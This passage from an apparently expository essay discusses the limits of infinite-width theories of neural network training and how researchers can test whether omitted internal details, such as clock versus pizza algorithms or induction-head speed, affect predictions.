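Simon and colleagues also state the theory's limitations. It describes networks as their width approaches infinity, while the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset. Settings transfer between two networks only if both are wide enough, and the usefulness of transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as width grows. Some studies suggest they stabilise quickly because a few statistics of the network also stabilise quickly. Extending the method to depth is harder. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth gives a different limit from dividing it by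 the square root of the depth. Transformers learn different solutions in the two limits, and researchers do not yet know which limit matters more.

Predicting the effect of removing a component requires different information from choosing training settings. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, width affected whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm, and the two responded differently when the researchers removed all but one circle. An engineer could choose good training settings for both networks without being able to predict this difference. Zhong and colleagues did not test the maximal update parameterisation, which might change the effect of width.

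Unfamiliar inputs raise the same problem. Gao and colleagues could predict their network's errors on long lists only because they knew the circuit.

### Irrelevant or only unmeasured?

A model can succeed even when it leaves out a relevant detail. The detail may have stayed constant in every experiment, or its effects may have cancelled out in the average. Researchers can test whether an omitted detail matters.

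The strongest option is to start with a more detailed model and prove that the extra detail doesn't affect the result, as Ermentrout and Kopell did. The proof also shows which assumptions the result depends on. Muşat and colleagues' theorem about induction heads is a partial example. It proves that most directions in weight space can be ignored, but it doesn't prove which of the remaining ones matter.

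A second option is to change the detail and check that the prediction still holds. The researcher also has to confirm that the change happened inside the network, since an intervention that did nothing would give the same result. In the constant-attention experiments, measurements confirmed that the algorithm had changed, so the results are good evidence that the choice between clock and pizza did not matter for final accuracy on that task. By contrast, Gibson and colleagues moved the first diversity threshold by slowing the induction head, so the speed of that circuit was a relevant detail.

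Researchers can also test whether measuring a network's internals improves the prediction, by training many networks with the same aggregate variables and checking whether the remaining errors depend on the internals. Chryseis Liu's alignment score for modular addition did not improve the prediction of test accuracy. This suggests that the internal detail was unnecessary for tracking the curve, although a single run is weak evidence. Nguyen and Reddy's results suggest that the internals can matter, because networks with identical settings ended up with different strategies.

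Each of these tests supports ignoring the details only for a particular quantity and within the range of conditions tested. The gas law, for example, becomes inaccurate at high pressure, where the size of the molecules and the forces between them matter. Fluid engineers can often tell in advance which details they need. They use the Reynolds number, calculated from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of the pipe, to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. With a similar number for hyperparameter transfer, researchers could check whether a small network was wide enough before training the large one.
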